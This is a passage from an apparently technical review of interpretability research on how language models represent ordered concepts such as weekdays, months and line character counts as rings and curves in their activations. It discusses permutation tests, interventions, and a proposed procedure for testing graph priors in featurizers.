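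Their third finding concerns parallelograms, such as the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" should form if the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". The researchers first searched among SAE latents and found mostly noise. They then tried early-layer activations for known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, but these candidate shapes were also far from parallelograms. One reason was that a leading direction mostly reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words in its group.

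To remove distractions such as word length, the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which finds a projection that brings the members of each known group together and moves different groups apart. The parallelograms then became much clearer. Removing word length seems reasonable, because it has nothing to do with the relation between a country and its capital. But the researchers gave the method the groups in advance, and they could not always interpret the directions it removed.

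A projection chosen in this way can create groups from noise. If three points in a plane do not lie on one line, projecting along the line through any two of them makes those two coincide. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so for any grouping of up to about 2,300 unrelated points, a suitable projection can collapse each group to a single point. The clearer parallelograms are therefore weak evidence on their own, and they concern the model's activations, not the SAE latents where the search began. The article describes a shuffled-label control for the lobes but not for this step. Shuffling which word pairs belong to which relation, and then choosing a new projection, would show how much of the improvement the method produces by itself.

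## Tests with held-out relations and interventions

Besides using null models, a researcher can test a structure's predictions about the real network in two ways. One is to withhold a relation from the method, such as the link between June and July, and check whether the result predicts it. The other is to change an activation and check whether the network's output changes as the structure predicts. Weekdays and months suit both tests because their order is well known and easy to withhold from training.

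### A permutation test for the order of the week

If a model arranges the days of the week in a ring, successive days should lie close together. To test this, a researcher can average the activations for each day over many prompts, then add up the squared distances from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday, and so on back to Monday. This sum is the smoothness energy on a ring graph. The researcher uses it only to score the activations, so a small value can't be the result of a penalty.

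Suppose the seven averages are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Days k steps apart are at distance 2 sin(πk/7), so an order that always moves forward by k days has a sum of squared distances equal to 28 sin²(πk/7).

| Order of the days | Sum of squared steps |
|---|---|
| Calendar | 5.27 |
| Calendar, with two neighbouring days exchanged | 8.66 |
| Alphabetical | 16.4 |
| Two days at a time | 17.1 |
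| Three days at a time | 26.6 |

The average over all orders is 16.3, and no other order does as well as the calendar.

The p-value is the share of orders whose sum is at least as low as the calendar's. There are 5,040 ways to list seven days, but starting on a different day or going backwards gives the same ring, which leaves 5,040/14 = 360 distinct orders. Even a perfect ring therefore can't give a p-value below 1/360, or about 0.0028. Twelve months have 19,958,400 distinct orders, so a ring of months can provide much stronger evidence.

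With that many orders, it is easier to test a random sample. If none of 1,000 sampled orders does as well as the calendar, the usual estimate is p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001. *ParaGeo* (2026) reports the same result for a different kind of data. This is the lowest estimate possible with 1,000 sampled orders, so the true probability could be far smaller.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran a closely related test on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. In every ring they fitted, the shortest round trip through the seven averages followed calendar order. The three models learned from similar text, so their p-values should not be multiplied as if the results were independent.

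David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, changed the correct answer by declaring a new order for the week in the prompt, such as one starting with Wednesday, then Monday. In large models, the activations just before the answer fitted the declared order better than any other. In Gemma-31B, the rank correlation between distances in the activations and distances around the ring of days was 0.87 for the declared order and −0.03 for the calendar order. A calendar graph would therefore be the wrong prior for these prompts.

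A small p-value shows that the labels are related to the distances, but not that the days form a ring. Suppose the activations separate the weekend from the working week and, apart from a little noise, contain nothing else. The 120 orders that keep Saturday next to Sunday, including the calendar order, then have the lowest sums, so p falls below 0.05 about 15 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. Shuffling the five working days only among themselves, and Saturday only with Sunday, corrects this but raises the smallest possible p-value to 1/120.

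The researcher also has to repeat any choices within each shuffle. If they report the layer with the clearest ring out of 32, each shuffled order should use its best layer too. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) looks for a direction that orders social roles from small-scale to large-scale. Its evidence for the order was strong when the direction stayed fixed across shuffles, but weaker when the researchers rebuilt it for each one.

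### Circles found without a calendar

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for multidimensional features. They clustered the decoder directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction. In GPT-2, they found separate circles for days of the week, months and twentieth-century years, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. The method did not use these orders, so they count as held-out relations.

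Luck almost certainly does not explain the month circle, even though the search covered 1,000 clusters in GPT-2. The chance that 1,000 random arrangements would include the calendar order is only about 1 in 20,000. The weekday circle is weaker evidence by itself, because choosing the best of four planes in a single cluster already raises the smallest possible p-value to about 4/360, or 0.011.

Engels and colleagues also asked whether each circle was one feature or a combination of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it into independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like different breeds of dog. A circle can't be split either way. Its coordinates are not independent, because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values, and they are usually active together, because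 most points have a nonzero value on both.

Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers used two scores. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where it gives the least. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. On the combined scores, the clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

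Combining the scores differently moved the months to 105th. The scores can therefore help narrow a search, but the researchers had already identified these three clusters by eye. They also acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical, so the model might not use an irreducible feature in its computation.

### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

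The researchers then trained a linear probe that maps the five leading principal components of the activations to a circle in calendar order. To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's position on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation.

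However, the probe still depends on the calendar. Seven averages differ in at most six dimensions, so a five-dimensional probe could fit a circle fairly well with the days in almost any order. Repeating the experiment with the days scrambled around the circle would show how much the order matters.

A further experiment largely avoids this problem by using the plane from the SAE cluster. A linear map can stretch or rotate a ring that already lies in a plane, but cannot change the order of its points. The researchers measured success by subtracting the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative value means the model preferred the new answer. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with the ordinary probe and −2.01 with the SAE plane. When they used the layer 8 probe and plane in layer 6, the ordinary probe had almost no effect (0.03), but the SAE plane still worked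 (−2.32). This is good evidence that the SAE had found something the model uses.

These interventions show that the model reads the starting day from the circle, but they don't show that it finds the answer by moving round the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that the related model Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, calculates 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February.

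The sum appears in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt. The researchers could not reliably find a ring of months at that token until layers 22 to 25. When they copied part of the activation for "6+8=" into a month question, the model answered February about as often as it answers unmodified month questions correctly. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month.

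Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports that, at layer 18, the model represents numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The researchers could change the answer by moving activations round these circles, but only after enlarging the circles tenfold, so the paper calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete". The copying experiments are better evidence because they used activations that the model had produced itself.

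### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth ring also suggests that points between two days are meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. They took this as a sign that the ring represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" had similar-sized effects. The researchers then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along a direction that separated early times from late ones, outside the ring's plane, changed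 the prediction by one to two hours.

The result of this kind of test depends on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations round the ring at a steady speed in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. In layer 28, close to the output, the same movement changed the output smoothly. The output scores of the weekday names accounted for part of the stepwise change in layer 2, but some remained without them. The model therefore seems to treat the ring more like seven separate states than a continuous circle, although the calendar order is real.

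A smooth response to steering in a late layer is weak evidence for a continuous feature. Bhalla and colleagues found their smooth response to temperature at layer 19 of the same model, so repeating their experiment in an earlier layer would be a useful check.

### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity with many more values, the character count of a line of text. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and estimate whether the next word fits. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model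 should start a new line.

The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95 per cent of their variance. Smoothness alone can produce such a curve, so the researchers also intervened on those six dimensions. Removing them greatly increased the model's error only when the next token was a line break. Within these dimensions, replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count could change whether the model broke the line.

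They also worked out how the model compares the count with the line width. An attention head, the part of a network that moves information between tokens, computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one. It attends most to tokens whose keys have a large inner product with the query. In a simplified version with circles, the current count i has angle iθ and the line width w has angle wθ. If the head rotates the count by an extra angle εθ, the inner product is

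cos((w − i − ε)θ)

The inner product is largest when exactly ε characters remain. If each number were represented only by a length along a single direction, the inner product would be proportional to iw, which does not peak at any particular difference between i and w.

The model's weights fit this account. Before the head's transformation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, the similarity was close to 1, with each count aligned to a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. This is strong evidence because the researchers had not used the head's weights to construct the curves.

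A single head of this kind would confuse some distances, such as 5 and 17 remaining characters. The researchers predicted that the model would need other heads with different offsets, and they found them. Each head's output varied almost along a straight line, but the combined outputs formed a curve that distinguished the distances.

The researchers also tested a prediction about when the model would make mistakes. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in records of code changes. The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly resembled code or delimiters.

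### Latents and curves as two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues could also describe the character count with ten sparse latents from a crosscoder. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strengths indicated positions in between. The activations reconstructed from these ten latents closely followed the curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

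The researchers regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. The latents divide the computation into many small pieces and interactions, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". With the curve, they could describe the comparison as a single rotation. A prior that favours one of them selects between valid descriptions rather than imposing one, in the sense used in the introduction.

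But the simpler description was harder to find. The researchers first tried probes and interventions without the latents and made little progress, because they did not know which quantities to look for. They learned from the latents that the model represents the current count and the line width separately. To fit a curve, they then needed a known quantity that varies along it, which researchers often lack for more abstract concepts.

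### Training a model towards a ring

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came close to testing a structural prior against wrong alternatives, but they trained the language model rather than a featurizer. They trained a small addition to Llama-3.1-8B's weights to move the model's layer 18 activations towards ideal number circles. The training did not reward correct answers, so accuracy on month questions is a held-out result.

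| Target for the activations | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.3 |
| Ideal circles | 73.3 |
| The model's own arrangement, enlarged | 61.9 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5 |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4 |
| Circles with the values shuffled | 10.2 |

Ideal circles did about as well as training on the correct answers, which gave 71.9 per cent. Shuffled values and random planes gave poor results, which shows that the improvement depended on putting the right values in the right plane.

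The advantage of circles over a line is less certain. The 73.3 per cent accuracy is the best result from many settings. When the researchers chose the settings using only questions with sums from 25 to 36, accuracy was 62.8 per cent.

The circles alone also do not explain the improvement. Copying the trained model's positions on the circles into the original model raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, whereas copying the 16 most-changed directions recovered over 90 per cent of the trained model's accuracy. Training towards a structure can therefore improve a model by changing other parts of its activations.

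### A proposed test for a graph prior

This proposed plan combines methods from the studies above and is not a published procedure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a calendar graph helps a featurizer find how a model represents months. The penalty is the smoothness energy of the featurizer's average code for each month.

1. Train the featurizer with the calendar graph, with no graph, with a randomly rewired ring, and with a plausible wrong graph such as alphabetical order. Keep any general shrinkage the same in all four.
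2. In the calendar graph, hide one edge at a time, and repeat the training for all twelve edges.
3. Repeat with several penalty strengths and random starting points.
4. Measure reconstruction error on new activations.
5. Rank the pairs of months that the training graph does not join by the distance between their codes, and check whether the hidden pair comes first.
6. Use each featurizer to move activations from one month to the next, in an early and a late layer, and compare the model's answers with those after random movements of equal length.

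Hiding the edge between June and July makes the test demanding, because the ring becomes a chain with those months at its ends, and the smoothest non-constant pattern on a chain puts its ends furthest apart. If the featurizer still places June next to July, the activations must have outweighed the penalty. In a denser graph that also joins months two steps apart, June and July would still share May and August as neighbors, so the researcher should check how well the remaining edges predict the hidden one without any activations.

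Varying the penalty's strength, λ, shows how much each graph conflicts with the data. For example, suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, and the model minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of squared distances between joined days. At λ = 0.1, the reconstruction loses 0.5 per cent of the variance with the calendar graph, which joins consecutive days, and 7.6 per cent with a graph that joins days three apart. These figures assume that the decoder cannot enlarge the circle to undo the shrinkage caused by the penalty.

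| | Revealing | Imposing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction as the penalty grows | Worsens least with the calendar | Worsens equally with every ring | No better with the calendar than with no graph |
| Order of the codes | Wrong graphs fail to produce their own order | Every graph produces its own order | Same with and without the calendar |
| Hidden edges | Calendar graph beats no graph and the remaining edges alone | Recovery no better than chance | Same with and without the calendar |
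| Interventions | Answers follow the calendar codes but not the wrong ones | Answers do not follow the order of the codes | Same with and without the calendar |

The revealing pattern could still mislead a researcher about how the model computes its answers. A featurizer might recover every hidden edge and change the starting month correctly even though the model finds the answer by ordinary addition, as Llama does. Copying activations between tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did, would help show whether this is the case.

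The imposing pattern could mislead if a supposedly wrong graph is partly right. Alphabetical order shares four of its twelve edges with the calendar: January–February, June–July, September–October and October–November. A random ring would share about two. A rewired graph might also join March and August, the third and eighth months, which fall at the same point on a number circle with period 5. The researcher should therefore use many rewired graphs and score the shared edges separately.

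If using calendar order makes no difference, the penalty may be too weak, or the featurizer may already find the ring without it. The researcher can check whether the test could detect a benefit by repeating it on prompts that declare a new order, using a large model in which that order is known to replace calendar order. The declared order should then work better than calendar order. If it does not, the original negative result is little evidence about the prior.
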